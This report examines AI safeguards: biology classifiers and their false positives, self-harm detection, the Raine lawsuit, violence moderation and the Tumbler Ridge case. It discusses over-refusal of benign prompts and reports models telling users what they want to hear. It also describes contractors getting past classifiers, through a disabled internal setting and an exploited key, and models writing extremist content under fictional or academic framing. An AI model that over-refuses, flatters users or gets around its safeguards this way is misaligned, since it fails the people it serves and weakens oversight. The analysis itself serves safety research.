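Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. In late October, it answered only about 54 of the 144 benign prompts. A week later it answered about 82, while its refusals of hazardous prompts barely changed. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that month that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives. If the same safeguards could block almost as many hazardous prompts while wrongly refusing about 28 fewer benign ones, many of October's refusals had added very little safety.

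Anthropic's August rewrite cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by 85%, but in October similar safeguards on another model still blocked most of BioTIER's harmless questions near the boundary. The two results are compatible because everyday health questions make up a much larger share of Anthropic's traffic than of BioTIER.

The system cards that developers publish with each model record how safeguards performed around the time of release. Developers can retune a filter at any time, so these figures may be out of date within weeks. BioTIER is also limited, because it uses single English-language questions without jailbreaks and doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or would help anyone.

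### Access for verified researchers

A vaccine laboratory's questions really are dual-use, so the laboratory needs Anthropic to know who is asking, and a better public classifier can't help it much.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to offer a small number of researchers from life science organisations a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. The cybersecurity safeguards would stay in place because these researchers have no special need for help with cyberattacks. The company has since introduced its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with biology safeguards that are more permissive but still in place.

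Marshall and colleagues propose giving scientists help with the dual-use tier if a developer has checked their identity and their institution oversees their work. This tier includes general methods for engineering viruses, measuring the amount of a pathogen in a sample, and growing it through repeated generations. The highest-risk tier would stay closed even to these scientists, except for specialists who test whether the protections work. BioTIER also tags prompts about pathogens and toxins that governments specially regulate, so a developer could refuse those prompts even from verified users.

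A user's identity is easier to check than their purpose. Marshall and colleagues warn that people may share or fake credentials, that institutions vary in how well they supervise research, and that a genuine scientist can still have a harmful purpose. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could presumably give its scientists real laboratories and job titles, so verified access works better against amateurs than against the well-resourced groups that led Anthropic to broaden its classifiers.

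Later monitoring can make up for some of this. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, including business traffic, to help it detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. It says it won't train on this data and that it logs any staff access. Keeping the data also burdens legitimate users. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that some customers chose arrangements under which Anthropic kept nothing, and expects heavily regulated organisations to start leaving.

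### When the classifier isn't running

For eleven months, 133 million exchanges by Anthropic's contractors ran without the biology classifiers, which in effect gave the contractors the loosest access of all. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so no flags reached the people who might have noticed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic judged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

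Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the search could have missed misuse by a red-teamer. The flagged material consisted of Anthropic's own tests, 62 transcripts that staff read in full, and about 378 transcripts from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic thinks that an attacker could probably have got hired by a vendor during this period, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Someone in that job could have repeatedly asked for dangerous information without looking out of place. If the 30 came from the 378 and only one of the 378 was real misuse, the sample had a 92% chance of missing it. If a fifth were real misuse, the sample would almost certainly have caught at least one.

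Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It assumes that serious help with a weapon takes sustained contact. Mowshowitz disputes this, since someone may be stuck on only one or two problems that a single exchange could solve. Anthropic's view seems right for a beginner, who would get stuck at many points, but Mowshowitz's objection is stronger for a trained scientist.

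Another failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, with no biology classifiers blocking its answers. A tip from outside the company alerted Anthropic, which closed the route the same day.

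Recall and false-positive rates describe only the traffic that a classifier receives. If it catches 99% of the harmful requests it checks but never receives 2% of the traffic, about 3% of harmful requests get through, and two-thirds of those were never checked. Improving the classifier to 99.9% would still let about 2.1% through. The real share could be higher, because attackers look for routes that the classifier doesn't cover. Mowshowitz suspects that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them without needing a jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought, and raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

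### Misuse by working scientists

The biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involve people who look a lot like legitimate users. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

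A grant application contains no step-by-step instructions, and it normally goes to funders who can turn it down. A classifier can recognise the subject, but funders and safety committees, who can ask the scientist about precautions, should judge whether the knowledge is worth the risk. The safeguards were also inconsistent. They stopped the chikungunya proposal, but in another disclosed case Opus 5 drafted an entire application on viruses related to smallpox.

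Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the cases it published, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The stricter safeguards may be part of the reason. But the cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and the public could not use Fable 5 until June. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, so their number can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is.

The bird flu case also shows how much a fallback to a weaker model depends on that model's lack of ability. The two models that researcher could still use, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, refuse only 28.1% and 41.1% of the hazardous prompts on BioTIER, while Anthropic's strongest models of the same period refuse more than 90%. Refusals therefore probably did little to limit the two models to mostly clerical help.

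### Models that answer what others refuse

People refused by one company's model can try another's. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts. Adding the answers of five other permissive models raised the total only to 388, so an attacker would have little need to try them. The four leading closed models that Marshall and colleagues retested in July together answered about 60% of the prompts. Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total, but people it refused could still get those answers from a competitor.

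The argument that strict safeguards burden biologists for no benefit has some merit for knowledge that any competent model has. It is weaker for Fable 5, which Anthropic restricted because of abilities it believed people could not find elsewhere. BioTIER does not measure accuracy, and a permissive model's protocol may contain the kind of error that caused many beginners to fail in the laboratory trial. An attacker who switches to a weaker model gets a worse answer, as a user does after a fallback.

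That advantage is temporary. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months in general capability. The gap may be longer or shorter in biology. If it is similar, blocking a question on Fable 5 delays the spread of an ability by some months, which may be valuable if governments and laboratories use the time to prepare. This also suggests that each restriction should have a review date, because it will keep hindering biologists after the protection has faded.

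Marshall and colleagues would prefer all developers to adopt the same minimum rules, so that attackers would gain nothing by switching models. They accept that common rules could also produce common blind spots, and one already exists. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one of the highest-risk themes, which the researchers do not name for safety reasons. That theme accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered.

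## Detecting and responding to self-harm risk

Safeguards against weapons protect other people from the user. With self-harm, the user is usually the person at risk, so a developer can't treat the typical user as an opponent. A safeguard that drives the user away may do harm even if it withholds all dangerous information. Worried parents, nurses and novelists also ask about suicide, and occasionally a user wants to push another person towards it.

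An attacker who wants a weapon has good reason to hide that intent, whereas some people in crisis say how they feel, often gradually. A chatbot can detect this only while they keep talking, and its response to one warning sign affects whether they reveal the next. If users learn that mentioning suicide gets them refused or banned, some will leave it out next time or present it as fiction.

### The same question after different histories

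Suppose a user writes, "I missed last night's tablet. Can I take two this morning?" If the conversation has been about hay fever, the model can give the usual advice not to double up and suggest checking the leaflet or asking a pharmacist. If the user has been describing a father with a failing memory, the model might add that a pill organiser would help.

But suppose that an hour earlier the user wrote that they saw no future for themselves, and later mentioned giving away their possessions. The model should still say not to take extra tablets, but it should spend most of the reply asking directly whether they are thinking about suicide and whether anyone is with them, and helping them reach a crisis line or someone they trust. A classifier that reads only the last message would give all three users the same score.

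We can estimate how much the history matters by multiplying the odds of risk by a likelihood ratio for each clue. The ratio is how many times more often the clue appears among people at risk than among everyone else. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, and the ratios are 2 for the tablet question, 20 for the statement about the future and 10 for giving away possessions. The tablet question alone raises the probability of risk to 0.3%. Adding the statement about the future raises it to about 6%, and adding the possessions to about 38%. With the losses assumed earlier for each action, the best response changes from a plain answer to an answer with support, and then to a redirection.

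The real probabilities would rise more slowly because the clues are correlated. Someone who sees no future is already more likely to give things away, so the second clue raises the probability by less than its ratio alone would.

Academic work on ordinary advice has found a similar problem. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge rated the answers on a seven-point scale, with and without a profile. For highly vulnerable users, the rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge had the profile.

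The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to each question. The answers still did not become as safe as they had seemed without a profile, even when professionals had ranked those facts as the most relevant. The study did not cover suicide. The researchers also did not formally check the AI judge against human ratings, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The result suggests that a model can give unsafe advice to a vulnerable person even after the person has explained some of their circumstances.

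### How common the signs are

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It wrote detailed guides to these signs (which it calls taxonomies), had outside experts review them, and measured how often explicit signs appear in real traffic. For a service with 500 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

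OpenAI's estimate for messages, 0.05%, is based on a broader definition that includes implicit signs, so the two figures can't be combined to work out how many such messages each person at risk sends. Neither figure covers people who are at risk but never mention it to ChatGPT.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the results a great deal when the signs are this rare. If a system flags some share of users, the true share is

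true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a system flags 0.20% of users and catches 90% of those at risk. If its false-positive rate is 0.05%, about 0.17% of users are at risk, but if the rate is 0.15%, only about 0.06% are. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate, which would be hard to detect in testing, cuts the estimate by two-thirds.

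The 0.15% figure is therefore a rough guide, though even a third of it would be a very large number of people. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap.

### How much ChatGPT's replies improved

OpenAI published these estimates with an update to GPT-5 that it had trained to handle such conversations better. It measured the change in three ways:

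- In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated model's replies complied with the desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the version released in August. The share of bad replies therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of about 61%.
- Mental health clinicians judged that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model, in a sample of 630.
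- In real traffic, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standard became 65% less common.

The clinicians' figure is a relative change, which doesn't show how often either model failed. A fall from 40% to 19% and a fall from 4% to 2% are both reductions of about half. The automated test used conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate isn't an estimate of failures in ordinary use.

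The 91% measures compliance with OpenAI's own written standard, and experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is. When clinicians rated the same replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed 71–77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance. If clinicians rate a fifth of replies undesirable, two people rating at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time. The clinicians also came from a network that helped OpenAI write ideal replies, so their ratings aren't a fully independent check.

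OpenAI also tested its latest models on long conversations built from real scenarios that were especially likely to cause failures. It estimated that the models stayed over 95% reliable, which is encouraging because long conversations had been a known weakness. OpenAI's further update in May 2026 did not include a newer estimate of how many users show signs of risk.

### Offering support instead of blocking

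On claude.ai, a classifier looks for possible suicidal thinking and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner shows users how to chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in their country. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the details of these services. The banner adds this information without ending the conversation, and Anthropic describes it as a way to direct users to human support.

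A false alarm then does little harm. At the accuracy assumed earlier, most users who saw the banner would not be at risk, but someone flagged by mistake, such as a novelist, can ignore a helpline number. The same classifier would be unacceptable if each flag ended the conversation. Anthropic's account gives no figures for how many people use the banner or whether it helps them.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking in September 2025, which the company said apply safety guidelines more consistently. Switching to a weaker model, as Anthropic's biology fallback does, would not suit a person in distress, who needs a better reply.

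Switching models mid-conversation can help a lot, provided that the new model can recover a conversation that has already gone wrong. Anthropic tested this with real conversations about mental health, suicide or self-harm that users had shared as feedback. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly, and a newer model had to continue as though it had written them itself. As in any long conversation, the earlier replies made it harder to change direction. The older Claude Opus 4.1 gave a suitable reply in only 36% of these conversations, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73% and Opus 4.5 in 91%.

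A similar test on flattery had much worse results. Anthropic gave models a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been telling users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of them and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive. It had reduced this tendency in Opus. This trade-off is difficult in conversations about self-harm, because a person in distress needs warmth, but a model that is too agreeable may agree when they say that nothing will ever get better.

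### Remembering warning signs

A person might describe feeling hopeless on Monday and ask the tablet question in a new conversation on Wednesday. By default, the model would have no record of Monday's conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short factual notes that a separate model may write when a conversation contains warning signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can use a note in a later conversation if the note is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long to keep using it.

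OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% in tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. It reports a 50% improvement in long single conversations, where the model needed better training but no note. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the first would still leave 40% of responses unsafe.

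OpenAI also rated the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could affect several later conversations. For example, if a note attributes a fictional character's suicidal thoughts to the user who wrote the story, that user may get oddly cautious answers to unrelated questions about medicine. In OpenAI's tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, so such effects are probably uncommon, though a few users could be badly affected without changing the average much.

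Privacy is a more serious objection. A note that someone was suicidal is sensitive health information, and the person may have told a chatbot because they didn't want anyone to record it. Limiting what notes contain and how long they last reduces the risk, but a system whose notes expire after a few days would miss a crisis that develops over a month. Still, the earlier conversation may be the only useful evidence for interpreting a message as ambiguous as the tablet question, so some short-lived record seems justified.

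### Telling a parent, a friend or the police

A banner leaves the user to decide whether to contact anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI announced controls that would let parents link their accounts to their teenager's, change how ChatGPT responds, and get a notification when the system detects acute distress. It was also working on letting people add trusted contacts. An adult who names a contact can agree to the intervention before a crisis, which removes much of the privacy objection.

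Axios points out that persuading teenagers to link their accounts could be difficult. Teenagers with the most to hide from a parent may be the least willing. Notifying a parent can also do harm if that parent is causing the distress. Someone has to weigh that risk before sending a notification, so notifications are a poor use for a classifier that is usually wrong.

At the accuracy assumed earlier, only about 12% of alerts would be correct. A higher threshold would raise that share. Suppose it detects 50% of people at risk and has a false-positive rate of 0.05%. In every million users, it would produce 750 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so 60% would be correct, but it would miss 750 people at risk instead of 150. A developer can use both thresholds with the same classifier, the lower one for banners and the higher one for human review or an alert.

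Age matters because the right response to a 15-year-old may involve a parent. ChatGPT allows users from the age of 13, with parental permission for those under 18, while Claude.ai requires users to be 18. If someone on Claude.ai says they are younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. The company has also been developing a classifier that looks for subtler signs of age. Its description of the two classifiers includes no accuracy figures. Closing a minor's account prevents further harmful replies, but it also cuts off a minor in crisis who is asking for help, so they should at least get crisis contact details first.

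In September 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Axios contrasts this with human therapy, using the case of a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. The chatbot did not encourage her, but it also did not report the danger, which a therapist would have had to do. The comparison is fair about the stakes, but a therapist has usually met the patient and can assess the danger before breaking confidence, while a company often has only the text of a conversation. An unexpected police visit could also frighten someone or teach them not to mention suicide again. Contacting emergency services still seems right when a trained reviewer finds strong evidence of immediate danger, because the loss of privacy is then much smaller than the risk to the person's life.

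### Anthropic's tests of long conversations

Anthropic uses simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm to test whether a model asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. The table compares the models' scores.

| Published | Model | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 56% | – |
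| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | – |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% (± 14) | – |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% (± 12) | – |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 94% (± 7) | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
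| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |

Most of the apparent improvement from 64% for Opus 4.6 to 94% for Mythos Preview may have depended on how Anthropic ran and graded the test. Anthropic scored both models with an updated method that used separate graders for suicide and self-harm, and the difference was statistically significant. But when Anthropic published Fable 5's results in June, it had updated the evaluation again, and the same Mythos Preview model scored 70%, a fall too large to be easily explained by chance. Sonnet 4.6's score hardly changed, so it went from 18 points behind Mythos Preview to 4 points ahead.

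The later regression is also uncertain. Fable 5 scored 12 points below Mythos Preview on the June version, but the margins were 13 and 14 points, about what 50 conversations per model would produce, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's policy experts, who read the conversations and found Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, slightly weaker overall than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 suggested substitutes for self-harm more often, although clinicians disagree about them and research has not shown that they reduce the urge. It was also more likely to describe a user's distress as depression when the user had mentioned no diagnosis, but it was better at acknowledging hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would change.

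The claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5's score from 58% to 96%, far more than the margin of error. With the prompt, the model suggested fewer substitutes and made fewer unprompted diagnoses, but its tendency to support users in avoiding professional help was only partly fixed. Its tendency to describe self-harm as an effective way to cope was harder to change by instruction. Anthropic says a line it later added to Fable 5.1's prompt only partly reduced this problem.

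Fable 5.1 did improve in other ways. It was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask directly about suicidal thoughts and to distinguish them from an urge to self-harm without wanting to die. It also stopped promising that a call to a crisis line would never involve the emergency services, a false promise that could leave someone feeling betrayed during a crisis. With the system prompt, it refused 0.45% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, up from zero without it. The large improvement that the prompt brought in long conversations outweighs this small increase in refusals.

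Few of these failures involve dangerous instructions. A filter for descriptions of suicide methods would miss a reply that gently reinforces someone's fear of asking for help. Grading such replies requires clinical judgement, which is one reason the scores change so much when the grading changes.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against the company. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

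The family alleges that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and isolated him from the people close to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. If that is true, the failure was in responding to the risk, so better detection would not have been enough.

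OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in a filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. His history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove what caused his death, but it is a weaker defence of the product's design, since people with such a history are the users these safeguards are for.

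The two sides' accounts of the conversations are compatible, because a chatbot could recommend a crisis line 100 times and still provide harmful information between recommendations. Someone who has ignored the same message 20 times is unlikely to respond to the twenty-first, so a system should treat repeated referrals as a sign that its approach isn't working.

The allegation that OpenAI should have ended the conversations raises a wider dispute about whether refusal protects people or abandons them. Ending a conversation guarantees that the model won't say anything worse, but it may also leave someone alone with the same thoughts or send them to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate refusing to give information from refusing to talk to the person. OpenAI's current approach is to refuse harmful details while calming the situation and guiding the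 user towards support. If the model does this reliably, it is better than either a full answer or silence.

The harder case is a model that has already started to fail, because it will give more bad replies if it continues. Ending the conversation would be better than that, but handing it over to a stronger model or a trained person would be better still. Anthropic's recovery test suggests that a handover to another model is realistic with only some models. Ending the conversation is therefore worth keeping as a last resort, with crisis details on the screen and an easy way to reach a person.

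A California court's *Order Re* (2026), on coordinating the ChatGPT product liability cases, now lists Raine's case among a much larger group. Coordination puts related cases before one judge, but doesn't decide whether OpenAI is at fault. Another case in the group concerns Amaurie Lacey, who died at 17. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* sets out the family's claims, including that GPT-4o's design tracked past conversations and mirrored users' emotions to keep them engaged. Carrying context between conversations is therefore part of both the alleged harm and OpenAI's later remedy, and its effect depends on whether the system uses that context to prolong the conversation or to recognise danger.

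More cases have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim over her daughter's death, and in October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Developers also can't assume that free speech law will protect them. In an earlier case against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

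### California's companion-chatbot law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, a definition that could include some general assistants. An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, publish the details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue.

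From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state how many crisis referrals they made. Companies have so far published these figures only when they chose to. But the number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. An over-sensitive classifier would produce a high count, and so would a chatbot that repeats a helpline number while its other replies get worse. OpenAI counted more than 100 referrals in the Raine case. A more useful report would include how many people contacted a service after a referral, and how often independent clinicians judged the rest of the conversation safe.

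## Violent fiction, extremist material and real threats

Sending the police to the wrong person can do far more harm than showing the wrong person a helpline number, so a developer has to know what kind of violent content a safeguard has found before choosing a response. *Depiction* describes violence, as novels, histories and news reports do. *Promotion* praises violence or tries to persuade people to support it. *Intent* means that someone wants to hurt a real person, and may appear as a threat or attack planning.

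### Depiction, promotion and intent

| | Main harm | Common legitimate users | Most useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depiction | Distress to readers, especially children; sometimes working instructions inside a story | Novelists, historians, journalists | Details that would work outside the story |
| Promotion | Readers join or imitate a violent movement | Historians, content moderators, counter-extremism researchers, screenwriters | Text that would still persuade if someone copied it out of the conversation |
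| Intent | Injury or death | Angry people who mean no harm, people who have received threats, security staff | A real target, along with the means or a time |

A model rarely needs to refuse to depict violence. Readers of a thriller don't check whether the bomb would work, so the model can keep the chemistry vague without weakening the story. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar approach to factual questions, in which ChatGPT is meant to discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons but leave out operational detail that could help someone carry it out.

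Promotion is harder because it harms people who never see the conversation. A recruitment speech is equally persuasive whether a historian or a recruiter asked for it, so the user's purpose matters less than the text the model produces. Historians mostly study existing speeches, which a model can translate or analyse, so they lose little if it won't write a new one. Screenwriters do need new material, but a model can write a speech that other characters interrupt and argue with, which is less useful to a recruiter than an uninterrupted one.

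Text is only evidence of a person's intent. Someone can write furiously about an ex-husband without intending to hurt him, and someone planning an attack can ask polite questions about opening hours.

### Why violent words are a poor signal

Suppose a novelist asks a model to polish this invented passage:

> Marlow waited in the courthouse car park with a pistol under his coat. The judge came out at six, as she always did. "You took my son," he said, and fired twice. There was blood on the windscreen.

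Another user, who has just lost a custody case, asks for help with a message to the judge:

> You took my son. You come out to the car park at six, as you always do. I'll be there.

A filter that looks for violent words would flag a novelist's scene with a weapon, gunfire and blood. It would let through a threatening message that mentions none of these, even though the message is the one that should worry us.

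A request for a threatening message is more likely to be part of a real threat if the message addresses a living person, shows knowledge of her routine and comes from someone with a grievance against her. But a novelist may want the same message as a note that a character leaves on a judge's car. Then only the rest of the conversation can distinguish the two requests. The novelist may have shared a chapter outline, while the user planning a real threat may have asked where the judge lives.

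The model can also ask who the message is for, which a novelist can answer in a few seconds. Someone making a threat can lie, but their later messages may contradict the lie.

### How moderation models label violence

A moderation model is an external classifier that scores text for several kinds of harm at once. Developers often call it a guard model when it checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's moderation service, which other businesses can use, gives each text a score from 0 to 1 in 13 categories. Two of these cover violence and graphic violence, and they include text that only describes it. Threatening harassment and advice on violent wrongdoing each have their own score.

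Llama Guard, an open guard model from Meta, puts text that enables, encourages or endorses violent crimes in one category. A fictional murder scene should therefore pass, but extremist propaganda and attack planning get the same label, although they call for different responses.

Separate scores let each business choose its own thresholds. Suppose the courthouse scene scores 0.95 for violence and 0.20 for threatening harassment, while the message to the judge scores 0.30 and 0.70. A business that blocks texts based only on a violence score above 0.5 would wrongly block the scene and allow the message. A website for crime writers could ignore the violence score and hold back anything above 0.6 for threats, which would correctly allow the scene and hold back the message. A homework app for children might use a low threshold for each.

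Changing thresholds can't make up for a missing category. OpenAI's service has no score for extremist propaganda, so it can detect a recruitment leaflet only through its scores for hate, violence or wrongdoing. A calm leaflet about brotherhood and duty could score low on all of them. The scores also don't indicate whether the judge is a real person.

For its own products, OpenAI combines classifiers with other tools, including reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and *hash-matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Hash-matching can recognise an exact copy of a known propaganda video but not a newly written text, and it can't show whether a recruiter or a researcher uploaded the video.

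### Over-refusal on violent subjects

Early safety training made some models refuse harmless requests that sounded violent. XSTest, published in 2023, tests for this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 machine-written prompts in ten categories, including violence.

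Current models seldom fail so crudely. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate with the claude.ai system prompt is far lower, at 0.34%. However, Anthropic averages this rate across 16 policy areas, so a much higher rate in one area could go unnoticed. If the areas are equally large and nearly all the wrongful refusals were about violence, the rate for violence could be almost 5%. At that rate, a crime novelist who makes 50 requests for a book could expect two or three refusals.

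*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tests violence as a separate category. Of its 1,235 tasks in English and Korean, 370 concern political violence, including threats against officials, recruitment and attack planning. Each task pairs a harmful prompt with a harmless one that uses similar keywords. A model that reacts only to keywords will either refuse both or answer both, so the pairs show whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

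Lee and colleagues also measure how serious a bad answer is. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain, and gave each a weight from 1 (generic information) to 3 (information that could directly enable severe harm). A safe refusal scores 0. Otherwise:

risk of an answer = total weight of the dangerous details it contains ÷ total weight of all the details on the list

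Suppose the list for an attack-planning prompt has two generic details with a weight of 1 each, one detail with a weight of 2 and one with a weight of 3, for a total of 7. An answer with only the two generic details scores 2 ÷ 7, or 29%, while an answer with only the most dangerous detail scores 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. Weighting works well for violence because one correct fact about a target's movements can matter more than a page of general information about weapons.

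Across the benchmark, models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English, partly because the jailbreak techniques in the prompts worked less well in Korean. When the researchers removed those techniques and asked directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were safer in English. A model's caution apparently depends partly on the language of a request, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the request is. A filter tuned on English threats could therefore be too strict or too lenient in other languages.

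Keyword pairs still don't measure how a filter treats particular professions. A novelist may need twenty violent scenes in a row, and a counter-extremism researcher may upload hundreds of manifestos to sort them by ideology. Each manifesto contains the material the filter is meant to detect, so the researcher could be flagged more often in a day than a real extremist is in a year. A similar problem occurred in 2017, when YouTube's automated removal of extremist videos also took down footage that activists had published to document the war in Syria.

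As with vaccine researchers, repeated flags should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban. A reviewer who sees that the account only asks for summaries and classifications could clear it quickly, and the developer could record that decision so that the next upload doesn't trigger another review.

### Extremist characters and academic exercises

Models can also make the opposite mistake and accept a respectable stated purpose too readily. Fable 5.1 did this slightly more often than its predecessor when users presented an extremist role as an academic or historical exercise. It still declined to provide the most dangerous operational steps in the tests, and Anthropic's policy experts did not see the problem often.

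Anthropic had found a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5. Across several policy areas, the model's failures were concentrated in requests the user presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. In those cases, it was more likely to write things it might have declined if the harmful purpose had been clearer.

Both findings are about promotion more than depiction. If a student asks how a fascist movement recruited unemployed men, a model can explain the movement's appeals and quote short examples. If the model instead writes ten paragraphs in a recruiter's voice, the student learns little more, and anyone can delete the opening line saying the text is for a history seminar and post the rest. A model should therefore judge the finished text as if that line were missing.

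Opus 5 did this well in a related test about elections. Asked to write reactions to a debate from a set of fictional people, it declined and explained that the posts could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. It had also improved at arguing with extremist claims, more often answering them with relevant law or research. That is more useful than a flat refusal to someone who is curious about an extremist idea but hasn't yet accepted it. However, one of its longer answers explained a refusal to help with coordinated posting in so much detail that the user could have learned how platforms detect it.

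Fiction needs a looser rule because writers often need convincing villains. A model can track how the requests develop. A writer's questions usually return to the characters and the plot. If each message contains less of the story while the questions about weapons and crowds get more exact, the claim that it is fiction is no longer a good reason to answer.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

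On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The shooter killed eight people, five of them pupils at the local secondary school, and injured at least 25 others. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gives the fullest early account. Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

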